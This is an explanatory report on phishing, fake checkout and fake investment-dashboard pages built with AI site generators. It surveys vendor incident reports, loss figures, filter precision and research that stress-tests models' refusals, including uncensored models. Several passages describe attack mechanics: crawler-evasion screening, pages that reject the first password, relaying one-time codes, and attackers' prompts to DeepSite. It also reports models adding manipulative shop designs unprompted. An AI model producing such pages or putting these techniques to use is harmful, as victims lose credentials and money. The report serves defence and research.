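# Fake login, payment and dashboard pages built with code-generating AI, and the filters against them

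## What a deceptive interface is and where it can be stopped

A deceptive interface is a web page or app screen that misleads people about who or what they are dealing with, so that whoever runs it can take their data or money. The best-known kind is the phishing page, which imitates a real organisation to obtain passwords, codes or card details. Phishing pages are much older than current AI, but language models can now write a working web page from a plain-language request, and site generators (services that turn such a request into a page and often host it too) offer this to people who cannot code. The companies that run these services must decide which pages to refuse, and the companies that host and display web pages must decide which to take down or warn about. Those decisions are difficult because much of what makes a page fraudulent is not in its code.

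### Three kinds of page

A fake login page copies the sign-in screen of a bank, an email provider or an employer and records what the visitor types, usually a username and password and often also the one-time code that the real service texts to the customer as a second check. These codes expire within minutes, so the page has to pass them on immediately. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) identified 292 Telegram bots (automated accounts on the messaging service) to which phishing pages sent stolen data, and queried them every three hours for 101 days. The 8,635 messages they received included 509 username and password pairs for financial institutions and large companies, 425 text-message codes and 370 payment cards.

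A fake checkout collects card details or takes a payment. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes messages, supposedly from a courier, about a parcel with an invalid address. The link leads to a copy of the courier's site, which is both a fake checkout and a fake login because victims enter either card details or online banking credentials to pay a small redelivery fee. Some victims also gave the scammers a one-time code, which let them add the card to Google Pay or Apple Pay, or get into the bank account from a new device.

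A fake dashboard shows the victim an investment account with a made-up balance. As the balance rises, the victim pays in more. According to the Singapore Police Force, some victims use fraudulent websites, others install fake apps from official app stores, and a few get small returns at first. When victims try to withdraw a large sum, the operators demand "fees" or "taxes". *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) places the fake platform late in a longer con, in which a stranger first wins the victim's trust online. The study confirmed 2,570 victims' accounts of such scams among 3,213 reports to public abuse databases.

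A fake dashboard may not collect passwords or card details, because the victim sends the money personally, by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. This is also the normal pattern in fraud more widely. In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. A filter that looks only for password and card fields would miss such a dashboard.

### What a phishing page needs

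A phishing page needs a convincing appearance, an input form, a way to send the data to the attacker, a web address, and a lure that brings people to it.

Code-generating models are good at producing the page's appearance and its form. Appearance means layout, colours, logo and wording, in whatever language the victim reads, and the form is a few lines of standard markup. Delivery is harder because it needs server code that receives the submission and stores or forwards it. Models can write this code too, but it does not always run correctly. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls a phishing page functional only if the whole chain works, from capturing the input, through processing on the server, to collection on the attacker's side, so a page that looks perfect can still fail. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025), written for the security company Gen Digital, reports that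 the free versions of a few site generators produced fairly convincing imitations of well-known brands, but only the design. Sending stolen data anywhere would have required a paid plan or separately written code.

A model that only returns code cannot supply a web address, but a site generator often can, because it hosts what it builds and gives each customer a subdomain. This is one reason criminals abuse these services. A model can also write the text message or email that lures people to the page, but someone still needs phone lines and accounts to send it. Police target these lines and accounts as well as the pages. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police disrupted 52,200 malicious websites, 47,500 mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines.

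### Kits, and pages written on request

Before models could do this work, a criminal either built the page by hand, which took some skill, or used a phishing kit, a ready-made package of page files and server scripts. Ousat and colleagues analyzed 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found much the same components across them. Page templates, often several to a kit, supply the appearance. Another component sends out the stolen data, typically by email or to a messaging bot. A third screens visitors, so that the crawlers of search engines and security companies get an error page or a harmless site while the victim gets the fake. This screening was missing from 284 of the kits (21.8%).

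Kits spread by copying, which leaves traces. Ousat and colleagues compared the structure of the kits' server code and found that 276 kits had exact structural matches. The same set of visitor-blocking files, under the same names, appeared in 126 kits. They conclude that reliance on kits makes phishing pages predictable and so easier to detect. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) gives a small example. Cloned university login pages that looked alike contained the same hidden form field with the same odd value, and many of the pages sent their data to a script with the same name. No public kit matched, so the template may circulate privately or belong to one group, but defenders can search for the traces in either case.

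When a model writes the page on request, the attacker needs neither the skill to build it nor a kit, and two fake pages for the same bank may share no code. That should weaken any detector that works by recognising shared files, but how much is less clear, because Ji and colleagues report possible fingerprints in the way generated pages handle styling. In the same tests, kits still worked more often than the average generated page, though pages from three strong models did better than the kits.

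### Reported losses

The newest full-year American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Singapore's figures are more recent and show a similar pattern.

| Place and period | Type of fraud | Reports | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $215.8 million | about $1,127 |
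| United States, 2025 | Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Singapore, January to June 2026 | Phishing | 3,104 | S$9.6 million | S$3,108 |
| Singapore, January to June 2026 | Investment | 2,256 | S$169.8 million | S$75,267 |

Phishing is reported more often than investment fraud, but investment fraud causes about forty times the losses in the American data. Judged by the money at stake, the fake dashboard is therefore at least as serious a concern as the fake login.

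The categories only roughly match the kinds of page, though. The FBI counts phone calls under phishing and Ponzi schemes under investment fraud, and neither needs a web page. It also gives each complaint a single crime type, which probably understates phishing losses. The FBI separately reports $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers, where a criminal gets into the victim's account. That is more than the entire phishing total, so at least $144 million of it must be counted under other crime types, and some of those takeovers presumably began with a phished password.

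The figures also don't show steady growth in phishing. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports that phishing complaints have fallen from nearly 300,000 in 2023. In Singapore, half-year phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million a year later.

These totals don't estimate the harm from AI-written pages. The FBI labels some complaints "AI related", including 803 of the phishing complaints, but the label means only that the complaint mentions AI, and a victim has no way of knowing whether AI wrote the page.

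### The same code, honest or not

Suppose a credit union hires a freelancer to rebuild its member login page. The freelancer asks a model for a page with the credit union's name and logo, and fields for the member number, password and texted code. A thief asks for the same thing. The model can return an identical file to both of them, and it is a correct answer to both requests. The difference lies in who runs the page and whom it claims to be, and neither can be determined from the code.

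The closest thing to a clue in the code is where the form sends passwords, since a legitimate login page normally sends them to the organisation's own servers or to a sign-in service it has chosen. But a page under construction often has no real destination yet, and an attacker can add one later, which limits what a filter on code alone can achieve. Dashboards are even harder to judge, because developers of finance apps fill the screens with made-up balances until the real data arrive, and a fraudster may show a victim exactly the same kind of demo.

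If someone with no visible connection to a bank asks for a copy of its login page that forwards passwords to a chat account, there is little doubt about the purpose. The hard cases are ordinary requests where the fraud happens later, at a web address the model had no information about.

### Manipulation on a genuine site

Researchers also use "deceptive" to describe designs on genuine sites that push people into choices against their own interest. These designs, also commonly called "dark patterns", include hidden costs and cancellation pages with no obvious way to cancel.

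Models often produce deceptive designs without being asked. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 write 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a cart, a search panel and a membership sign-up. They varied whose interests the instructions put first and repeated each combination six times, which gave 1,080 components. Four annotators with design backgrounds checked these against a published catalogue of deceptive designs, and a pattern counted only if at least two annotators agreed. Of the components, 603 (55.8%) contained at least one such pattern.

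Deceptive designs were much more common in some parts of the shop than in others. They appeared in all 72 banners for current deals, 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of account-creation forms, but only 5.6% of search panels. Instructions to pursue business goals such as maximising sales raised the overall share of components with deceptive designs from 52.5% to 68.3%. Instructions to follow good usability principles lowered it to 46.7%, but that drop was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with 216 more components, a prompt built on human values such as privacy and informed consent produced the lowest share, 38.9%, compared with 54.2% for the plain prompt on the same subset. With only 72 components per prompt, this difference was not significant either.

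The 55.8% includes some fairly mild tactics. Colours meant to nudge the shopper, such as a red button to create urgency, account for 226 of roughly 1,060 instances. No shop in the study pretended to be a different shop, so the figure doesn't measure how often models produce phishing pages.

Filter builders have a practical reason to separate impersonation from manipulation. A classifier that learned both under one label could flag more than half of the shop components that honest customers request. A missing privacy policy is also weak evidence of fraud, because Chen and colleagues found that 51% of the generated account-creation forms that collected personal information lacked one. Manipulative design deserves attention, but the remedy for something like a red button is a better default design, not taking the page down.

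### Points of control

Between the making of a model and the moment a victim types a password, there are six places where somebody can intervene. In order:

1. **Training data.** Whoever assembles the examples can leave out phishing pages and kits, or replace the real brands in them. Honest login pages teach most of the same skill, so this can only do so much.
2. **The model.** Its developer can train it to refuse requests for fraud. If the model is openly available, other people can undo that training, and the result is known as an uncensored model.
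3. **The request.** The service that runs the model has the wording, any screenshot the customer uploaded and the history of the account.
4. **The generated code.** Before handing the page over, the service can check which brand it displays, which details it collects and where the form sends them.
5. **The host.** The company that serves the page knows its address and has some record of the customer, and it can take the page offline. Domain registries have similar power over the address itself.
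6. **The browser.** Browser software can compare the finished page with its real address just before a person types anything, and show a warning.

Anyone who runs an uncensored model on their own computer or uses a phishing kit avoids the checks on requests and generated code, but still faces those of the host and the browser. Ousat and colleagues regard browser makers as the main line of defence even now. However, by the time a browser blocks a page, the page is live and the messages have gone out.

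Payment companies are another line of defence, outside the page itself. When Ousat and colleagues passed on the card data they had found, the issuers cancelled the cards that were still active. With a fake dashboard, the bank transfer may be the last chance to stop the loss. Singapore's major retail banks have strengthened their rules for blocking or holding transactions that would move large sums out of an account.

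### Precision, recall and the base rate

All these checks make mistakes, and three quantities describe how much the mistakes matter. Recall is the share of bad pages that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are bad. The base rate is the share of bad pages among all the pages the filter examines.

Suppose a site generator produces 100,000 pages, of which 100 are phishing pages, so the base rate is 0.1%. Its filter catches 90 of the 100, a recall of 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate pages, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged pages are phishing pages, so the filter's precision is about 8%.

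In general, with recall r, base rate b and a false-alarm rate f (the share of honest pages that the filter wrongly flags):

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose the developers test this same filter on a collection that is half phishing and half honest. The base rate is now 50%, and the formula gives a precision of about 99%, even though the filter has not changed. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform on a live service, unless it is reported with the false-alarm rate and the expected base rate.

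To reach even 50% precision on the 100,000 pages, the filter could raise only 90 false alarms, fewer than one per thousand honest pages. Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged page. It could be quite useful for choosing which pages a human reviews, since about one in twelve would be phishing instead of one in a thousand. But if flags triggered automatic bans, the filter would shut out eleven honest customers for each criminal.

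## What attackers have built with site generators

Nearly all the public evidence on what malicious pages built with site generators look like, and how common they are, comes from security companies. These companies sell protection against phishing and write about the attacks that their own products or researchers find. Since mid-2025 they have described criminals using at least five site generators: Vercel's v0, Lovable, Bubble, Tencent's EdgeOne Pages and DeepSite. They document individual attacks fairly well, but their numbers are much weaker, and in several cases they don't explain how they know that AI wrote the page.

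### Copied sign-in pages on v0

Okta runs sign-in systems for other companies, so its customers' login pages are an obvious target. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) reported in July 2025 that attackers had used v0, an AI site generator from the web-hosting company Vercel, to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including one Okta customer. The attackers also hosted the copied logos on Vercel's servers. According to De la Hoz, a page looks more legitimate when all its parts come from one trusted platform, and it may also evade detection methods that look for logos on scattered or known-bad servers.

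Okta's researchers then tried the same thing. Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025) describes a video in which a one-sentence prompt produced a convincing copy of Okta's own login page.

De la Hoz doesn't say how many pages there were. Vercel restricted access to the ones Okta had identified and worked with Okta on a way to report others. Axios reported that Okta had no evidence at that point that the attackers had captured any passwords, but had seen them put up more v0 sites during its weeks-long investigation.

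De la Hoz says attackers built some phishing pages with v0, but says only that Vercel hosted some others, which imitated Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency companies. Later reports by other companies often blur this distinction. De la Hoz also notes that the code-sharing site GitHub has public copies of v0 that people can run outside Vercel's control.

### Lovable, as a doorway and as the whole scam

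Lovable hosts the sites it generates on its own domain, free for small users. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, from August 2025, is the most detailed account of how criminals have used a single generator. Proofpoint screens email for organisations, and it had flagged tens of thousands of Lovable links as threats every month since February.

The largest campaign it describes, in February 2025, involved hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The messages claimed to share a file and linked to a Lovable page with a small arithmetic puzzle. Anyone who solved it was sent to a fake Microsoft login page, which came from Tycoon, a phishing kit that criminals rent, rather than from Lovable. Tycoon immediately relays each entry to the real service, which lets it capture the password, the one-time code and the session cookie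 (the token that keeps a person signed in). A June campaign worked the same way, using emails that appeared to come from the recipients' own human resources departments.

In these cases, AI built at most the page that victims saw first. The attackers stole the passwords with an ordinary commercial kit, and they could have put any other page in front of it.

In June 2025, a campaign with a similar structure targeted users of Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service. Nearly 10,000 messages led to a Lovable page with Aave's branding, which sent visitors on to a second imitation at a different address. The second site asked them to connect their cryptocurrency wallets. Proofpoint thinks the likely goal was to empty the wallets, but reports no thefts.

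The UPS scam, by contrast, ran entirely on Lovable. Nearly 3,500 messages, also in June, pointed to a fake UPS site that collected personal information, card details and texted codes, then posted them to a Telegram channel. The attacker had built the site from a Lovable project with "harvester" in its name. Like every project made with a free account, it was public, so any other user could copy it and change the branding and Telegram details with a prompt. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it.

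A project that strangers can copy and rebrand works like a phishing kit. This matters for detection because generated pages sometimes share code when attackers start from each other's work instead of an empty prompt. A service that removes one such project should presumably look for its copies too.

Some Lovable pages got visitors to download software instead of asking for passwords or other secrets. In late July 2025, a fake German invoice page led visitors to download malware that gave the attacker control of their computers. Kaspersky's *AI-generated websites are distributing legitimate remote access software to use in attacks* (2025) describes a later campaign in which Lovable-built pages posed as sites for cryptocurrency wallets, antivirus programs and password managers. Visitors instead downloaded Syncro, a legitimate tool for controlling computers remotely, which the attackers used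 to try to steal their cryptocurrency. Like fake dashboards, such pages can get past a filter that looks for password fields.

Lovable matched Proofpoint's findings with a group of phishing sites that its staff had already discovered, and took down hundreds of domains in the same week. It had also begun to screen prompts and scan published projects that July.

### Vercel again, and Tencent's EdgeOne Pages

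By spring 2026, the reports covered more platforms. In March, Kaspersky described phishing campaigns that used Bubble, a no-code app builder, to make intermediary pages, much as Tycoon's customers had used Lovable.

In May the email-security company Cofense published another report on Vercel, *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026). It describes emails from supposed recruiters at Nike, Adidas, Ferrari and Louis Vuitton. The links open a calendar invitation or a careers page, followed by a fake Facebook or Google login. One of the Adidas cases also used a Telegram bot. Other pages copied Microsoft's sign-in screen, and a fake Spotify login sent the victim's password to the attacker and then opened a page that asked for card details.

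DeHarty says that v0 made the calendar and login pages in the job scams but doesn't say how Cofense established this. DeHarty also calls Vercel an AI web development tool, although it is a general web host and v0 is one of its products. The only measure of scale is a chart of Vercel's appearance in phishing from 2022 to 2026. Since v0 did not exist before 2023, the early part of the chart must be about hosting, and the later part doesn't separate hosting from the use of v0. DeHarty reports no action by Vercel, but advises reporting malicious pages to the company and warns that an attacker can easily put up a new page after a takedown.

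Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight* reports that the email filter INKY had blocked more than 6,000 messages to over 2,000 organisations since December 2025, all with links to password-stealing pages on free Vercel subdomains. Kaseya sorts the messages into three campaigns and treats them as abuse of free hosting. So two companies described much the same kind of page on the same host, and only one of them attributed it to AI. Both could be right about their own cases, but a reader who added the cases together would overcount the AI-built pages.

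In June, Kaspersky (2026) reported more than 8,000 phishing emails in 30 days that led to pages on Tencent's EdgeOne service. The emails, in English, Korean and Russian, went to industrial companies, sales firms and government bodies, among others. The senders posed as a "corporate email support team" and warned that the recipient's login would expire in 48 hours. The linked page was a plain form for a name, an email address and a password. Kaspersky mentions no response from Tencent.

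A form like this takes very little skill to write by hand. EdgeOne mostly gave the attackers speed and an address on a respectable company's servers, which many security tools trust. The page also didn't imitate any particular brand. This is a problem for reference-based detectors, which identify the brand a page appears to belong to and check whether the address matches.

### BlueKit, a kit with an AI assistant

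BlueKit is a phishing kit sold by subscription, and its sellers advertise an AI assistant with it. The data-security company Varonis obtained access to the kit in the spring of 2026 and tested it. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes a control panel where customers can buy web addresses, set up fake pages, read the stolen data and watch what a victim's account shows after login. Customers pick each page from ready-made templates, and the sellers advertised more than 40 of them at the time.

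BlueKit's AI assistant offered several models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Varonis could get only the default, an uncensored version of Meta's Llama, to work. The testers gave it a detailed brief for a fake Microsoft 365 security check aimed at an executive of an invented company. They expected a finished lure but got an outline with placeholders for the links and QR code, and text that still needed editing. Varonis had also hoped to find BlueKit in a live campaign but had not yet done so.

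The kit grew considerably over the next six months. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) counted 97 imitated brands in 176 variants as of September, including Amazon, Booking.com, Google and Apple. These figures cover what the seller offered and don't show how many customers BlueKit has or how often they use each template.

"AI-powered" is therefore a poor description of the fake pages, at least as they were in April. The test from the inside found AI only in the drafting of campaigns. The assistant may well have improved since then, and the developer may use AI to produce new templates, which would help explain how quickly they appear. Defenders are still dealing with a kit, and checks on requests or generated code can't reach it.

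### DeepSite and the recorded prompts

Hugging Face, best known as a place where developers share AI models, also hosts small web applications called Spaces. One of these, DeepSite, generates websites. In *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the security company Aikido had found 42 phishing pages on Spaces imitating Microsoft, PayPal and 26 other brands. DeepSite had produced 29 of the pages.

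*Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a bulletin from the security-data company Reput.io, adds that the attackers' prompts asked DeepSite to hide the pages from search engines and common automated page-fetching tools. Some also asked for a page that rejects the first password, so that the victim types it again. Aikido reported the pages on 16 October, and all of them were paused or offline by 29 October, 13 days later. That is a long time in phishing, although some of the pages may have gone down much earlier.

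These prompts are the most useful evidence in the record for people who run generators, because they can show intent that a picture of the finished page would not. A login page can have an honest or dishonest purpose, as in the case of the credit union's freelancer, but it is hard to think of an honest reason to ask for one that refuses a correct password on the first attempt.

Making victims enter their password twice, which lets the thief catch typing errors, is not specific to AI. Guardio's *AccountDumpling* describes a phishing operation against Facebook users in which some of the fake pages, hosted on Vercel, did this and then asked for up to three rounds of one-time codes.

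### Signs that AI wrote a page

Investigators rarely see the prompt. Usually they have only the page and its address, and they infer the rest.

The most common clue that a generator made a phishing page is an address on the generator's own domain. This is fairly strong evidence for Lovable, which mainly hosts what its customers have built with Lovable. It is weaker evidence for Vercel and Hugging Face, which host whatever people upload. Aikido's figures allow a rough estimate of the error. Of the 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face Spaces, 13 (31%) were not among those attributed to DeepSite, but judging by the address alone would have credited DeepSite with all 42. This is a small sample from one host, and another AI tool may have written some of the 13, but it is the only case in the record that allows such a check.

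In September 2025 Trend Micro reported finding fake verification pages, of the kind that led to Tycoon, at 52 addresses on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify. It presented the counts as a sign that criminals were turning to AI site builders. That is a reasonable reading of the 43 on Lovable, but the evidence is weaker for the other 55, because Vercel and Netlify are general web hosts and an address there doesn't show whether a page was built with an AI site builder.

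Generated pages can also be hosted outside the generators' domains. Paying Lovable customers can use their own domain and remove the "Edit with Lovable" badge that free sites carry. An attacker can copy generated code to an unrelated server or run one of the public copies of v0. Counting pages by the generators' domains therefore misses an unknown number of generated pages and includes some that people wrote by hand.

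Phrases left over from a chatbot's output are a more direct sign of AI use. Kaspersky found two phishing pages aimed at users of the cryptocurrency exchange KuCoin that contained wording such as "As an AI language model", according to Nigeria Communications Week. On other pages, aimed at users of the Gemini exchange and the Exodus wallet, scammers had published the model's refusal to give detailed login instructions.

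Text like this leaves little doubt that a model wrote the words, but a model may not have written the code, because a scammer can paste a chatbot's answer into an old template. The phrases aren't evidence of fraud either, since they also appear on honest sites whose owners published in a hurry. Their absence means almost nothing, because anyone who reads the page before publishing can delete them. A count based on these phrases is therefore a minimum, and there is no way to tell how far below the true number it is.

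Comments in the code raise the same difficulties. Models tend to write a lot of them, often a neat label above each block and a full sentence about what the block does. Tutorials have similar comments, and so does the work of tidy human developers, which phishers have always copied. Many web-building tools also strip out comments when they package a site for publication, so a generated page may reach the investigator with none. The styling habits that Ji and colleagues noticed in generated pages might survive better, since the browser needs the styling to display the page.

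Even a perfect test for AI authorship would be a bad test for phishing, because most people who use site generators are honest. Knowing that AI wrote a page can help investigators trace it to an account or connect it with other pages from the same source. But it is a very weak reason to block the page, and it gets weaker as more honest people build sites this way.

The best evidence that an attacker used a site generator is the generator's record of who requested what. Aikido's 29 pages are convincing evidence because the attackers' instructions to DeepSite also came to light. Usually only the platform has such records, and platforms have published very little from them.

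### What the vendors count

The reports use different units, and they differ just as much in how well they support the claim that AI was involved.

| Report | Figure | What the figure counts | Basis for the claim that AI built the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Hoz, July 2025 | None | – | Okta observed the use of v0 and reproduced it |
| Proofpoint, August 2025 | Tens of thousands a month | Links in emails | Lovable addresses |
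| DeHarty, May 2026 | No total | – | Stated without explanation |
| Kaspersky, June 2026 | Over 8,000 in 30 days | Emails | EdgeOne addresses |
| Malwarebytes, October 2026 | 97 brands, 176 variants | Templates for sale | Weak: an AI assistant comes with the kit |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | 42 pages, 29 from DeepSite | Pages | Attackers' prompts to DeepSite |

Counts of emails, pages and domains can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The 8,000 emails Kaspersky reported might all lead to a handful of pages, whereas the group of sites that Lovable took down had hundreds of domains. A large number of emails may reflect a busy mailing operation and have little to do with how the attackers made the page.

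Each company also sees only part of the traffic. Proofpoint mostly sees the email of its client organisations, so its figures are likely to miss most scams that reach people through private accounts, messaging apps or search results. INKY's figure of 6,000 covers only messages it blocked, so it leaves out the attacks that got past the filter and did the damage.

A monthly count of malicious links is also hard to interpret without a count of legitimate ones. Witts (2025), in *Hackers Are Vibe Coding Phishing Websites To Steal Credentials*, notes that investors valued Lovable at $1.8 billion eight months after its launch. In a service growing that fast, the number of malicious links could rise steeply while their share of all links fell, and none of the reports gives that share.

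The companies behind these reports also have products to sell. De la Hoz ends by recommending Okta's passwordless sign-in product, and DeHarty puts staff training first, which Cofense sells. The advice may be good, and the commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, since anyone can check a screenshot or a takedown. It is more likely to affect headlines and the choice of what to publish. Findings that go against a company's interest therefore deserve extra weight. For example, Proofpoint says that AI-written emails and scripts have had little impact so far, and Varonis admits that BlueKit's assistant was disappointing.

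Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) cites about 19,000 web domains registered to imitate major retailers in the three months before the 2025 shopping season. Nearly 3,000 of them already hosted phishing pages or fraudulent shops. These figures cover fake shops however they were made, so they don't show what share of the sites AI built.

Published reports contain almost no data on victims. Guardio did report about 30,000 compromised Facebook accounts, but only some of the pages in that operation were on Vercel, and nothing shows that AI made them. The fake UPS page on Lovable sent its data to Telegram, so the method Ousat and colleagues used to count stolen passwords might also work for generated pages.

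### The share of all phishing

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public, is the usual source for the total number of phishing sites. It counted 892,494 unique phishing sites, which it calls "attacks", in the third quarter of 2025. BrandShield's *AI Phishing Sites* gives APWG's figure for all of 2025 as 3.8 million.

The 29 DeepSite pages are equal to less than one in 100,000 of that total, which shows only how few cases anyone has documented to that standard. The comparison doesn't estimate the share of pages built with AI, because Aikido looked at a single host and the two counts are from different years.

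The larger vendor figures can't reliably be compared with the phishing totals, although doing so gives a much higher share. In August 2026 Kaspersky reported more than 390,000 phishing attacks in 12 months that used Vercel, Netlify, Cloudflare Workers, GitHub Pages or IPFS, which is about 10% of 3.8 million. But the two organisations define an attack differently and cover different periods, and the five services put pages online whether a person or AI wrote them. Proofpoint's tens of thousands of Lovable links a month also look large next to the 250,000 to 350,000 phishing sites that APWG recorded each month that summer. But Proofpoint's figure includes links to malware, and a single site can have many links, which is why APWG prefers to count sites.

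The security-training company KnowBe4 has classed a far higher share of phishing, 86%, as AI-driven. Securonix's *Trusted Login, Stolen Session* repeats the figure but limits it to KnowBe4's own data. "AI-driven" also covers much more than AI-built pages, since criminals can use a model for the email alone.

Changes in the phishing total are also weak evidence of AI's effect, because the total depends on many other things, including how many people report pages. It fell in the third quarter of 2025, from more than 1.1 million in the second, although criminals had been using Lovable since at least February. It then rose by 13.8% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, according to BrandShield.

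There is no reliable figure for the share of phishing that uses AI-built pages. The documented cases show little more than that the share is above zero. In principle, researchers could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of phishing sites from a shared list such as APWG's and having the companies that run the generators check it against their records. That would still miss pages made with models that people run on their own computers. In the meantime, a company that runs a generator can measure its own base rate of phishing pages by having people review a random sample of the pages it hosts, including those its filter has passed.

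## Testing what a generator will produce

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models directly to see how easily they produce phishing pages. Reports of attacks can't show this, because they cover only the pages that criminals made and someone caught. The test results vary widely. GPT-4 succeeded ten times out of ten in one early study, while a small uncensored model succeeded about one time in twelve in 2026. Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted as success.

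A request for a phishing page can fail in four ways. The model may refuse. It may return code that a browser shows as a blank or broken page. The page may display properly but look little like the brand named in the request. Or it may look right but fail to capture what a visitor types. A useful test measures refusal, rendering, likeness and function separately, because a refusal is a safeguard, while a form that doesn't work is only a coding error that the next version of the model may not make.

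### Setting up a test

The choice of brands affects the result. Ji and colleagues, whose October 2026 study is the most thorough so far, chose one famous brand from each of four categories that phishers often target: Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo. They deliberately left out smaller brands, since a poor copy of a little-known company's site might only mean that the model had seen few examples of it. That makes sense for comparing models, but a company that wants to know its own exposure should add the smaller banks and shops in its market, because safeguards may protect them less. Even among the four famous brands, GPT 5 refused 24% of requests for Wells Fargo and only 12% for Facebook. An invented brand is a useful control, since it shows how the generator handles an ordinary request for a login page.

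Testers should give every model the same requests and report the results for plain fraud requests separately from those for requests designed to get past safeguards, because a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which kind it describes. The set also needs honest requests, like the one from the credit union's freelancer. Without them, a generator that refused to build any login page would get a perfect safety score, even though it would be useless to its customers.

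Small tests can overstate or understate how often a generator produces a functional page. If none of n independent requests produces one, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean result on 200 requests therefore leaves room for a rate of 1.5%. If ten out of ten requests succeed, the true rate could be as low as 74%. Slightly different requests also tend to produce nearly the same page. In Ji and colleagues' data, 73% of the pages fell into the largest group of lookalikes for their model and brand, so even a large test provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

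Testing whether a generated page works requires made-up passwords and a server closed to the public. If the service also hosts the pages it builds, a test page may go live as soon as it is generated, so an outside tester needs the company's permission and a quick way to take the page down.

### Early tests counted features

Saha Roy, Naragam and Nilizadeh (2023), in *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT*, tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had it imitate 50 brands, including in ordinary phishing pages and eight kinds with features for avoiding detection. Three computer science graduate students, each writing their own requests, needed between 8 and 11 to get a basic imitation of Amazon that passed on what visitors typed, and up to seven more for the hardest variant. The student who specialised in security did about as well as the one who had never studied it. But all three could program,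 so the exercise showed little about what someone who can't program could do.

A larger study within the year, *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023), compared 80 pages each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Three members of the team rated how closely each page resembled its target on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of GPT-4's pages averaged more than 4, whereas 80% of Bard's scored around 2.8 or less.

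The team graded each page's function pass or fail, and a page passed if it included every feature requested. GPT-4 passed on 72 of its 80 pages, GPT-3.5 on 65, Claude on 64 and Bard on 41. On ordinary phishing pages, without the evasive features, GPT-4 and Claude both scored ten out of ten.

These scores don't show that the pages would have captured a password. A model can write a form, a button and a server script but connect them incorrectly, for example by directing the form to a file that doesn't exist. A reviewer with a checklist would find all three parts and pass the page. Ji and colleagues criticize the earlier work for this, and it is the main reason they ran each page instead of inspecting it.

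Saha Roy and Thota's team hosted 160 of the best generated pages and 160 designs made by people, reported all of them to the main blocklists, and monitored them for up to a week. Security tools flagged the two groups at rates that did not differ significantly. The researchers had made sure none of the pages could collect data, so even this live test didn't show whether the original versions worked.

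### Guardio's score out of ten

Guardio's *VibeScamming* (April 2025) tested whole products, not just models. The security company opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable, and played a beginner who wants to send text messages that lead to a fake Microsoft login page. The requests followed a branching script, in which each product's answer determined the next request. Guardio gave a product points for complying, with more points for results that would be more useful to a scammer, up to a total of 380. It then converted the total to a reversed scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most resistant to abuse.

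ChatGPT scored 8.0, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. If the conversion was linear, those scores correspond to roughly 76, 217 and 312 of the 380 points. ChatGPT and Claude refused the opening request but gave some help later. Lovable built the page at once and put it online.

A single score like this combines refusals, page quality, advice on avoiding detection, hosting, data collection and the wording of the text messages, which are better kept apart. Lovable got 19 of the 20 points for hosting largely because it hosts everything it builds, a feature its honest customers also want. The score also doesn't show whether a page worked. In the opening stage, Lovable's page looked the most convincing but stored nothing, and Lovable declined to add storage until later in the test. ChatGPT's first page had no working submit button. Guardio mentions no repeat runs, so it isn't clear how much the scores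 would change if the test were repeated.

The test results are also out of date. Lovable began screening prompts three months after the test and later made Guardio its supplier, so Guardio now scans every site created on the platform. Guardio, which ran the test, therefore has a commercial interest in the product that did worst in it. It promised to extend the benchmark to more products but doesn't seem to have published a second round. Guardio later needed a fake shop for *Scamlexity*, its test of AI-driven web browsers, and Lovable produced a convincing copy of Walmart's from one prompt. This suggests that the problem still existed then, but a single page can't show how often it happens.

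### The largest test so far

Ji and colleagues sent 30,192 requests to 14 models. They class four as commercial: GPT 5, GPT 4.1, Gemini and Llama 4. Six are smaller models that anyone can download, and the last four are uncensored. The first ten accept images and got 518 requests per brand. The uncensored models accept only text, so they got 296 per brand, plus another 296 per brand that stated the purpose openly. Each request included a written description, a screenshot of the real login page, or that page's code.

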